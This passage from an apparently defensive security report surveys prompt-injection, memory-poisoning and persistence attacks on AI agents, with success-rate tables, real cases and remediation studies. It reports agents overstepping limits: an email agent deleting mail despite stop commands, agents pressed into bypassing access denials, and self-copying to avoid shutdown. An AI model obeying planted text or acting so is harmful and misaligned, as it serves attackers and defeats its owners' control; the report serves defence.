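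The defences are a login on every server, a separate key for each agent, and tokens that expire quickly and grant few permissions. Anbiaee and colleagues found that A2A did not strictly limit how long tokens for sensitive operations lasted, and that its tokens tended to allow more than a task required. An organisation can set tighter limits itself. None of these defences stops an attacker who controls the agent through injected text, because the agent will use its valid token on the attacker's behalf.

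### A user or an insider

Developers have had more success blocking attacks that a user types than indirect ones, which are planted in material the model reads. According to OpenAI figures reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attempts and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. Both figures cover text that tries to override the developer's instructions, which an insider may not need to do.

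A receptionist might tell a clinic's agent that the manager has approved sending some patients' letters to a new address, which the model can't check. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its earlier model Opus 5, so newer models are not always more cautious about such claims.

The mail system can check whether a request is allowed by applying the receptionist's permissions instead of the agent's wider ones. This defence fails when the agent uses a single account for everyone, since the mail system then cannot tell who asked. It also fails when the receptionist is allowed to send the letters. The clinic must then rely on supervision and logs, as it would without an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve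 those with high stakes. The human approver adds more protection than the extra agents, because agents running on the same model may all accept the same false claim.

### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent pipeline

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 attack vectors on a system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator gave tasks to five specialist agents, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output, and collected their results. The researchers wrote 50 malicious texts for each vector and reworked those that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

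| Route | What the attacker does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overrides the standing instructions | 22% |
| User input | Poses as a system message | 18% |
| User input | Redefines the task midway | 16% |
| Tool output | Poisons a retrieved document | 48% |
| Tool output | Poisons a reply from an outside service | 44% |
| Tool output | Poisons a tool's description | 42% |
| Tool output | Adds fields that carry instructions | 38% |
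| Agent messages | Puts instructions in an agent's reply | 36% |
| Agent messages | Imitates the format of system messages | 34% |
| Agent messages | Floods the receiver with long replies | 28% |
| Agent messages | Sends subtasks outside the planned chain | 26% |
| Orchestrator | Redirects tasks to the wrong agent | 32% |
| Orchestrator | Corrupts the combined result | 28% |
| Orchestrator | Stops the workflow from ending | 24% |

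These rates come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. Paul and Nandy tested every vector on all three models and reported only the highest rate for each vector, which could come from a different model each time. Their overall figure of 31.2 per cent therefore assumes a pipeline that always uses the model most vulnerable to each attack. A real pipeline on any one of those models would have had the same rate or a lower one, and a pipeline on a leading 2026 model should have a much lower one. With 50 attempts per vector, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points either way, so the order of neighbouring rows means little.

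Attacks through tool output succeeded 43 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for user input, and that gap is too large to be noise. The order is the same in OpenAI's 2026 figures, but the rates are far lower. A team could reasonably use the study to decide which channels to protect first, but not to estimate how often an attack on its own system will succeed.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences to the standing instructions. Agents signed their messages and attached a record of origin. A sanitiser at each agent's boundary checked the format and length of incoming text and looked for instructions in it. A gateway outside the models limited each agent to the tools for its role. A monitor compared the traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

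| Defence in place | User input | Tool output | Agent messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence covers every column, which is a good argument for combining them. Together they added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, and the sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless text.

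Some of Paul and Nandy's results are hard to accept as reported. They give an overall rate of 4.2 per cent with all four defences, but the rates in the bottom row average about 3.2 per cent when weighted by the number of vectors. Signing cut attacks through agent messages by 91 per cent, even though a compromised agent with its own key could sign a malicious reply. The sanitiser made no difference to those attacks, although it sat at every agent's boundary.

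The attack texts were also fixed, and the researchers had refined them to get past the standing instructions, not the new defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better, and cite Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, which found that such attackers succeed more than 85 per cent of the time against leading defences. The results for the tool limits are the most likely to hold, because the limits don't depend on recognising an attack. The limits reduced injection through tool output only from 43 to 34 per cent, but in the tests they blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

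### Success rates for current models

The most recent independent figures come from Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a December 2026 UA.News article on the company's risk tracker, gives the probability of compromise through indirect injection across 15 attacks. The probability was 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's Claude models did almost as well as the Gemini models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

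UA.News' wording could mean that these percentages are the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, while Fakti.bg calls them attack success rates. If the first reading is right and the attacks are independent, Nemotron's rate per attack is about 17 per cent and Argon's about 0.16 per cent. On either reading, the choice of model changes the risk more than most defences that a security team could add afterwards.

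In its September 2026 card, Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from past contests, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios of coding, tool use and operating a computer's graphical interface. It is a demanding test of known attacks, but its attacks are not rewritten when they fail against a new model, as a real attacker's would be. Anthropic also notes that models targeted in the contests tend to score worse because people had tailored attacks to them.

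People in the contests do adapt their attacks. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers regard these rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, and a real attacker usually would not. An attacker who can continue the conversation might do better. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed models, compared one-turn with multi-turn attacks and found that the models ranked in a different order.

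The success rate of attacks on a model also depends heavily on where the model works. The news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later figures, gives a rate of 80 per cent for the same model in a browser without safeguards and 7 per cent with them. Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview had a rate of 0.43 per cent through a graphical interface and failed one of 148 browser tests. Because rates vary by task and have fallen sharply within a few months, a rate from an old system card or a different kind of task is a poor guide.

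*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. This claim is inconsistent with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5 per cent. Independent tests of defences are even scarcer. Baek and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed had tested a defence against attackers who adapt to it.

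### Many attempts at a low rate

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p$ = 1 per cent and $n$ = 200, this gives about 87 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
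|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Attempts are independent if one failure has no bearing on the next attempt, but real attempts seldom are. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 17.8 per cent chance of a breach per attempt, the formula predicts a 79 per cent chance after eight attempts and near certainty after 20. VentureBeat reports 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, and 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Some situations evidently resist almost every attempt, while others are breached quickly.

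Suppose one clinic in a hundred has an agent that always obeys a certain email, and the agents at the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who sends the email 200 times to one clinic chosen at random still has only a 1 per cent chance of success, not the 87 per cent expected if the attempts were independent, because repeating the email doesn't change the result. An attacker who sends it once to each of a thousand clinics can expect to compromise ten. That expected number is $np$ whether or not the attempts are independent, so the formula's weakness doesn't reduce the risk from an attacker who doesn't care which clinic they compromise.

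The formula understates the risk if an attacker learns from each failure, because $p$ then rises with successive attempts. Attackers can also practise on one model before attacking another. In 2025, Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reported that between 15 and 50 per cent of attacks carried over to other models. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit. This fits a constant average success rate but doesn't prove that attempts were independent, since participants could switch scenarios when one proved too hard.

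A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Willison (2026) describes an email agent on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of one in 2,000 would still produce such a run about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 more emails would almost certainly succeed at least once.

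A defender can reduce the number of attempts as well as the success rate. A clinic can do this by blocking a sender after the first flagged message, or by limiting how many emails from strangers its agent processes in a day. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, holding an attacker to ten independent tries cuts the chance of a breach from 87 to 10 per cent. Sender limits do not help much against an attacker with many addresses, or against text on a web page that the agent visits every day. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where one success could do irreversible damage. For the clinic, that would include leaking a patient's letter, but not a false delivery date, which it could correct.

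## How a compromise persists

A compromise is persistent if it survives the end of the session in which it began. The clinic's manager can easily correct a false delivery date in the calendar, but if the agent has also saved the date to its memory, the error can return the next day when the agent loads the old entry and uses it again.

A compromise can persist in an agent without any malicious program on disk. A language model retains nothing between sessions, but an attacker can influence later sessions by altering the stored material that is loaded into its context. A single line stating that a supplier has changed banks would be enough. A virus scanner would not normally flag that line, because it is ordinary text in a file meant to hold text.

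Conventional malware also threatens computers that run agents. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered add-on for Anthropic's coding agent. Users of the code editor Cursor could download the add-on for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. It installed the attacker's login key on the computer and created start-up entries or scheduled jobs so that it would run again after a restart. Cursor said that 5,000 or fewer users were affected. Wiping the computer would remove all of this, but not a false entry in a memory that the agent's provider stores online.

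### Five places where a compromise can live

Attackers can leave something behind in five kinds of place, and cleaning one of them does nothing for the others.

| Place | What reactivates it | New session | Different model | Rebuilt machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside documents that the agent retrieves again | A search or task that brings up the document | Survives | Survives, though the new model may not follow it | Survives, because the document is stored elsewhere |
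| Long-term memory | Software that loads the memory or searches it | Survives | Survives, though the new model may not follow it | Survives if the memory is online or in a backup |
| Instruction, configuration and skill files | Starting the agent or opening a folder | Survives | Text may lose its effect; commands that ordinary software runs do not | Survives if the files return from a backup or shared project |
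| Credentials, scheduled jobs and spawned agents | The attacker logs in, a timer goes off, or an agent is still running | Survives | Keys and timers survive; a spawned agent may still be using the old model | A stolen key survives until someone revokes it; jobs and agents survive if they run elsewhere |
| Shared services | Any agent's next call to the service | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The entries in the last three columns follow from where each item is stored, not from experiments.

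A poisoned email in the clinic's mailbox is an example of the first kind. The agent may read it again whenever it searches for the fridge supplier. Clearing the agent's memory or replacing the computer doesn't remove the email, because it is stored on the mail provider's servers. If the text is on a web page instead, the attacker can also change it between the agent's visits, which a later section covers as a way of steering agents remotely.

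Long-term memory can make a temporary instruction permanent. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a new supplier's PDF containing a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the account details but not the expiry date. In July it uses the saved details to pay an invoice into the wrong account. By then the PDF may be forgotten, and the memory entry looks like any other supplier preference.

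Chen and colleagues also ran the same attacks on agents using three different models, from DeepSeek, MiniMax and OpenAI. In each of their 24 set-ups, between 48 and 74 per cent of the planted memories went on to produce the harmful result. They did not test whether a memory planted under one model still worked after a switch to another, but their results suggest a team would be unwise to assume that upgrading the model will make a poisoned memory harmless.

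Instruction files tell an agent how to work in a particular folder, and configuration files hold settings that software reads before the model produces anything. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a malicious instruction file, aimed at OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a real customer's computer. The company Forever Security stopped that attack and then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the real malware. Codex followed the file in more than 90 per cent of attempts, but only when the user had worked in the folder before, so that Codex trusted it.

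Codex changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer. Every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Deleting the instruction file would not have reversed the change, so a clean-up has to cover what the agent altered as well as what it read.

Files of this kind can also reinfect a wiped computer if the developer downloads and opens the same project again. @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) reports on a self-spreading program that the security company GMO Flatt Security found in widely used software packages in July 2026. The program rewrote the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools so that opening an affected project would run it again. It was built on a worm called Miasma, which SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found wired into seven configuration files across different tools.

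Stolen credentials let an attacker return without relying on any text the agent reads. Forever Security also wrote a file for Claude Code that presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. Claude made the change in about half of the tests, and its traffic then went through a server the researchers controlled. The traffic included the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. A copied token keeps working until it expires or the provider cancels it, even if the user deletes the file and restores the settings.

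Scheduled jobs reactivate a compromise when nobody is using the agent. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that by default wakes every 30 minutes to work on its own. If an attacker has altered its instructions, it will act on the altered version within half an hour. An agent can also create helpers and pass its instructions to them, and closing the first agent does not necessarily stop the helpers.

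Shared services are the easiest to overlook, because they belong to no single agent and nobody resets them when rebuilding an agent. Even if the clinic cleaned its first agent completely, that agent could read the false bank details again in the shared supplier notes. Ge points out that an infected agent may also keep adding poisoned entries to a shared knowledge base as it works. Other agents would read these entries and might write more, so the clinic would have to stop every agent that uses the notes before cleaning the notes themselves.

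### Retrieval-dependent and retrieval-independent persistence

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence by how the malicious text gets back into the context. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in a document, email or calendar entry and returns only if a search happens to retrieve it. In retrieval-independent persistence, which they consider stronger, the text is stored in a memory that the application loads into every conversation.

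The difference matters less over a long period. Suppose a poisoned email comes up in one of every 50 sessions. By the formula from the previous section, the chance that it comes up at least once in 100 independent sessions is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. An agent that runs every half hour completes 100 sessions in just over two days.

How a poisoned entry loads affects whether a test will find it. An entry that loads every time will be in the context whatever a tester asks, but one that depends on retrieval appears only when the question is on the right topic. A test that asks a clinic's agent about vaccine storage could therefore miss a false entry about a supplier's bank account.

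Whether a compromise is retrieval-independent or retrieval-dependent depends on how the software loads the store, not on the store's name. OpenClaw loads a file of behavioural rules into the context every time it calls the model, so a change to that file is retrieval-independent. But many long-term memories are too large to load in full, so the software searches them for entries relevant to the current task. In the home-automation case that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, all four memory systems they tested found the planted rule through a search, so the poisoned entries were retrieval-dependent even though they were in long-term memory. A security team has to find out what its own software loads and when.

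Text can also return to the context without affecting what the agent does. Across their 24 set-ups, Chen and colleagues found that malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases. Agents recalled it in a later task in 76.1 per cent, acted on it in 53.7 per cent and produced the harmful result in 50.3 per cent. The largest drop was between recall and action. The recall rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed each later task to overlap with the planted entry. They also assumed that the malicious content had already reached the agent, so the 84.2 per cent does not measure how often outsiders can get content into an agent's memory.

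In Brodt and colleagues' table of 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, 17 include some form of persistence. Of these, nine are retrieval-dependent, six are retrieval-independent, and one persisted through a code repository. The remaining one lasted only as long as the session, so it falls outside the definition of persistence used here. None of the three cases from 2023 had any persistence. Most of the entries are demonstrations, and the table shows what researchers and attackers have managed to do, not how often it happens.

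### From a demonstration to commercial use

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the best-known early case. In this 2024 demonstration, a web page made ChatGPT's Mac application save an instruction to long-term memory. In all later conversations, ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server. The attack worked only because text from a web page could lead ChatGPT to write to memory and the application could send data out by loading an image from elsewhere.

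OpenAI fixed only the second weakness, the image route. The blogger had reported it in April 2023, and OpenAI partly closed it that December, in the web version only. In May 2024 the blogger reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. A demonstration of the full attack followed in June, and in September OpenAI closed the image route in the Mac application. This stopped the theft of conversations by that route, but web pages could still plant memories that fed users false information.

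In January 2026, the security company Radware published another such attack, called ZombieAgent. According to SecurityWeek, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT contained rules that changed how it used its memory. From then on, ChatGPT read an email from the attacker every time the user sent a message, and saved any sensitive information the user shared. ChatGPT normally does not allow its memory and its connections to services such as Gmail to be used in the same chat, but the planted rules bypassed this restriction. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware told OpenAI about the flaw in September 2025 and that OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

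Researchers created those two cases, but Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were trying to plant memories for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The prompts tried to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. Most of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for both a summary and a lasting memory.

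Every case involved a legitimate business, and Microsoft traced the practice to free tools whose makers advertised them as a way to improve a company's visibility in AI answers. This is good evidence that people outside research attempt memory poisoning, but weaker evidence that the attempts succeed, because Microsoft counted prompts, not altered memories. Microsoft says the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported.

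The method also gets around the priority that models give to a user's words over web text, because a prompt filled in by a link arrives as the user's own request. An assistant would need to ask before saving anything from such a prompt, or refuse to save it.

A stored entry that favours an honest company's website can still be dangerous. Microsoft notes that many of these websites carry comments or forum posts by visitors. An assistant that has stored the site as authoritative may also give more weight to those comments, including any that contain instructions.

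### How MITRE ATLAS records the technique

MITRE ATLAS uses the technique *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) for changes to an agent's context that persistently alter its behaviour. Its sub-technique *Thread* covers a poisoned message that remains in one conversation. A second sub-technique, *Memory* (AML.T0080.000), covers changes that carry over to future chats. ATLAS lists both direct and indirect prompt injection as ways to make these changes to memory.

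Microsoft filed its cases under three codes. The code for clicking the link comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers, and the codes for prompt injection and memory poisoning come from ATLAS. A team that records only the memory poisoning code would have no record of how the poisoned entry got into memory.

The Memory entry describes a database that belongs to one user, which fits ChatGPT better than it fits the clinic's shared supplier notes. MITRE covers poisoned tools in a separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in which an attacker alters a harmless tool that an agent already uses. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, does not yet link the memory technique to any digital artefact, such as a file or log, that a defender could examine.

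### Finding what an attacker left behind

A record of where each memory entry came from is useful after an attack as well as before one. If the clinic learns that an email was malicious, it can look up every entry that the agent derived from it. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes a common format for agent memory with an optional source field, and reports that this record was the most effective means of recovering a poisoned memory store. Munirathinam also designed the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation.

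Such a record has two weaknesses. If an agent condenses ten emails into one entry, deleting that entry because one email was malicious also removes what the agent learned from the other nine. A genuine source can also be compromised. In the July 2026 attack that @IT describes, the malicious packages had passed through the projects' official publishing process, so a valid certificate of origin would not have exposed them.

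Teams can also keep a dated copy of the agent's memory, instruction files, settings, scheduled jobs and keys, and compare it with the current state. The comparison would reveal a new line about the supplier's bank even if nobody suspected the email it came from. This works best if people can read the memory. Ge notes that OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files that administrators can inspect without special software.

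Munirathinam proposes a format that allows this comparison before an entry takes effect. A reviewer sees how the proposed entry differs from the current memory, and searches cannot return the entry until the reviewer approves it. Munirathinam's software can also learn to automatically approve the kinds of entry that a reviewer always accepts. This saves work, but an attacker's entry that resembles routine ones would then take effect without review.

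Logs help only if the agent cannot change them. OpenClaw's logs are in an ordinary folder, and Ge warns that a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. An append-only log, which accepts new lines but no changes to old ones, would preserve the evidence.

Monitoring an agent's behaviour has worked poorly in the one case with figures. Playtech's *Hackerii se ascund în spatele AI-ului* cites an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike of Sandworm_Mode, a worm that attacks software developers and uses their coding agents. Of 14 behaviours that CrowdStrike examined, nine left a signal and only two were clear enough for CrowdStrike to alert customers. The others looked too much like a developer's normal work, since coding agents routinely read credentials and run scripts. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the worm would also go off for harmless agents.

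Microsoft advises security teams to search email and chat messages for links that open an assistant with a prompt about remembering or trusting a source. The search identifies people who may have clicked one. To find out whether a memory changed, someone still has to check the saved memories in the assistant's settings.

### Removing it without losing the rest

The crudest remedy is to erase the memory or restore a copy from before the attack. If a false entry dates from three weeks ago, restoring an earlier copy would lose the clinic three weeks of legitimate changes, including new contact details and delivery times. The clinic would also need to know the date of the attack, since a copy from the wrong day could restore the false entry. Brodt and colleagues reviewed a related defence, which continually resets the system and changes its storage keys. They judged it hard to deploy and harmful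 to usability, because the agent loses continuity, but they did not measure these effects.

Chen and colleagues measured how often more selective removal also destroys legitimate memories. After poisoning an agent's memory, they asked it for a general clean-up without naming the false entry. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3 per cent of the poisoned cases, but they also kept all the legitimate memories that the test required in only 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases. Roughly a third of the successful removals therefore destroyed something useful. The standard is strict, since losing a single required memory counts as a failure, but a missing allergy note or supplier contact could matter a great deal.

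The success of selective repair depended heavily on the software around the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, it succeeded in 93 per cent of poisoned cases on the agent program OpenClaw and 24 per cent on another, Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once and used a language model judge that agreed with human reviewers about 91 per cent of the time, but neither limitation could account for a gap that large. A team should therefore test repair on its own combination of software rather than rely on a published rate for the model or the memory system.

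Some systems make it hard to delete a single entry. Munirathinam found that Cognee, an open-source memory system, does not give outside programs the identifiers they need to do this. Other systems mark an old fact as invalid but keep it, which preserves the history for auditors. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents stop using facts marked invalid. They gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question and passed the results to one of nine models. No system enforced the change in every case.

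Two of the five systems returned both versions. They ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The usual software passes the model only the text of each fact, without the mark that shows it is out of date. If the clinic's manager had marked a fraudster's bank details as invalid, the ordering agent could still receive two account numbers with nothing to show which was current. One of the two systems returned both versions only after the researchers changed its default setting, so the problem depends partly on configuration. A record of each policy's origin would not have helped, because both came from the organisation itself. Shen and colleagues built a check that withholds outdated entries when an agent reads the memory. It works where the system exposes the mark or where the two facts plainly conflict.

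Removing a false entry from an agent's memory does not undo what the agent did because of it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a targeted rollback. The software records which memories contributed to which actions and later entries. When someone identifies a faulty memory, the software traces everything that depended on it, keeps whatever a trusted source independently supports, deactivates the rest and redoes only the affected work that matters to the answer.

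In 150 test cases, this method recovered the correct result 85.3 per cent of the time, against 77.3 per cent for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also kept all the legitimate memories and needed 41.8 per cent fewer model calls. However, because it redoes less of the work, the errors came back in 26.6 per cent of cases, compared with 12.1 per cent for the alternative. A clinic might accept that higher rate for delivery dates but choose the more thorough method for bank details. The tests began with faulty memories that someone had already identified, so they don't show how well a team would find them. Rollback also can't recover a payment that has already left the bank.

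*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a gentler system, DREAM, which gradually weakens suspicious entries and reinforces good ones. This could limit the damage when the system wrongly suspects an entry. In a test with several cooperating agents, one of which passed on malicious information, the agents completed 92.96 per cent of their tasks. This figure does not measure how much of the malicious content remained.

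An attacker can keep using stolen keys after the memory is cleaned. For the July 2026 worm, GMO Flatt Security recommended that victims install a safe version, delete the altered settings and replace every credential on the affected machines, including those for cloud services and code repositories. It also told them to check their accounts for packages they had not published. Credentials need replacing after the cleanup, because an attacker whose program is still running can read the new ones as soon as someone installs them.

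No published study appears to have measured how often replacing credentials ends a compromise of an agent. Replacing them would fail if the attacker had used the old key to create a new one, or if an unknown agent still held a valid token. The clinic therefore needs a list of every key, scheduled job and running agent before an attack, because it can't revoke access it doesn't know about. A later section describes the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where a communication channel reappeared after a clean-up.

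## How control passes from authorised to unauthorised hands

False bank details in the clinic's agent memory do no harm until an agent pays money into the account. A fraudster then decides where the clinic's money goes, although the agent, its software and its login still belong to the clinic. This is unauthorised control, which means that someone other than an agent's principals sets its actions, or that its actions go beyond the authority those principals gave it. To work out who has control, a security team needs to know who sets the agent's goal, whose authority the agent uses and who can stop it.

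### Goal, authority and the power to stop

The clinic can lose any one of these and keep the other two. If a fraudster's email leads the first agent to search for patients' letters, the fraudster has set the goal, but the agent is still using the mail login the clinic gave it, and the manager can still close the program at any time.

An agent can exceed its authority while still pursuing the goal it was given. For example, a manager asks an agent for a delivery date. The agent can't open the courier's site with its own login, so it uses the bookkeeper's password, which it found in an old email. It is still doing the manager's task, and the manager can still stop it, but nobody authorised it to use the bookkeeper's account.

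Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lost control of an agent in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she reported that an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox tried to delete emails despite an instruction to seek approval and repeated commands to stop. She said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, when the software shortens a context that has grown too long. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted and that Yue had to intervene physically. Ending the program or blocking its mailbox login works however the model responds, whereas a stop command typed into a chat is just more text for the model to process.

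Control can pass into the wrong hands in four ways, and each gives a different set of answers.

| What happens | Who sets the goal | Whose authority is in use | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider replaces the goal | The outsider | The clinic's, through the agent | Closing the agent and removing the outsider's text |
| A confused deputy serves the wrong person | A user or agent with no right to the result | The agent's own | Refusing the request |
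| Someone steals or imitates an identity | The thief or impostor | The clinic's, through a stolen key or false name | Cancelling the key or checking the name |
| The agent exceeds its mandate | The principals, with additions by the agent | The clinic's, beyond what the task allowed | Limits outside the model |

### An outsider replaces the goal

Prompt injection usually changes only the agent's goal. The agent keeps its software, credentials and permissions, so the calls in the clinic's logs are valid. Staff can spot signs of the attack by looking for calls unrelated to the task, such as a search for patients' letters during a job about a fridge, but only if the log records the task beside each call.

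An outsider's instruction to an agent can be legitimate, such as a supplier's request to confirm a delivery address. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if it comes from a source that has not logged in and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

To regain control, the clinic stops the session, deletes the email and everything the agent saved from it, and reverses whichever of the agent's actions it can. It needs new keys only if the agent could have revealed the old ones.

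### A confused deputy serves the wrong person

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for a person who lacks it. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee who is not allowed to open the salary database asks an agent to list everyone's pay. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query. The employee has logged in legitimately, and no hidden text is involved.

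An agent can also gain unauthorised control through another agent. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent without a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Where agents can create helpers, an agent may also launch one with permissions it lacks.

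*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term more widely, for any agent that injected content manipulates into using its authority for an attacker. That is reasonable, since the attacker does borrow the agent's authority, but the narrower sense is more useful for deciding on a repair. Deleting a malicious email ends an injection, but it would not stop the employee from asking for the salaries again.

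As with a stolen key, the logs look legitimate. If the salary database records only the agent's account, an employee's query through the agent looks the same as the payroll manager's, so the log must also include the requester's name. Regaining control means checking the requester's entitlement before each query and finding out what the agent has already given the employee, but it doesn't require cleaning the agent.

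### Someone steals or imitates an identity

An attacker can pose as the agent or as its owner. An attacker who has copied the agent's calendar key can change appointments from another computer while the agent keeps working normally. The calendar service will attribute the changes to the agent. The clinic can detect them by comparing the service's log with the agent software's own record, because any change the agent never requested must have come from somewhere else. Closing the agent would not stop the attacker, so the clinic has to cancel the key and any others the attacker created with it.

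*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested the other kind of imitation on Discord, a chat service. A researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. The agent detected the trick in their existing channel by checking the account's ID number. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. In that channel, the agent accepted the false name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access.

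In a case like this, a log that stores display names would attribute the attacker's actions to the owner. The real owner may also be unable to give the agent orders, and would have to restore administrator rights from outside the agent. Software that checks the account ID in every channel would prevent the attack without relying on the model's memory.

### The agent exceeds its mandate

Siu and colleagues describe a cooking agent, asked to find a recipe and order the ingredients, that also adds a new frying pan to the basket because the recipe recommends a particular brand. They call this task drift. They reserve agentic misalignment for an agent that pursues a goal of its own, such as copying itself to another server to avoid shutdown. OWASP's list covers agents that act on their own under Rogue Agents. The largest real case of this kind is the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, described in a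 later section.

The logs again contain valid calls, but this time the agent read nothing hostile. The clinic has no email to delete or thief to lock out, so after reversing the purchase it has to narrow the agent's permissions, change its instructions or replace the model.

### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, reports experiments in which agents exceeded their authority during office work. Irregular, a security company, built a network with working servers and applications for a fictional firm called MegaCorp. The agents ran on public models from leading AI companies, which the report does not name. Their standing instructions never mentioned security or hacking, but included the kind of encouragement developers add to make agents persistent.

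In the first scenario, a user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in a restricted report on the company's internal wiki. A lead agent gave the job to an analyst agent with an ordinary account, which was denied access and reported that it could not continue. The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have its helpers work creatively around obstacles. The lead agent sent the analyst back with increasingly frantic demands until the analyst obtained the report.

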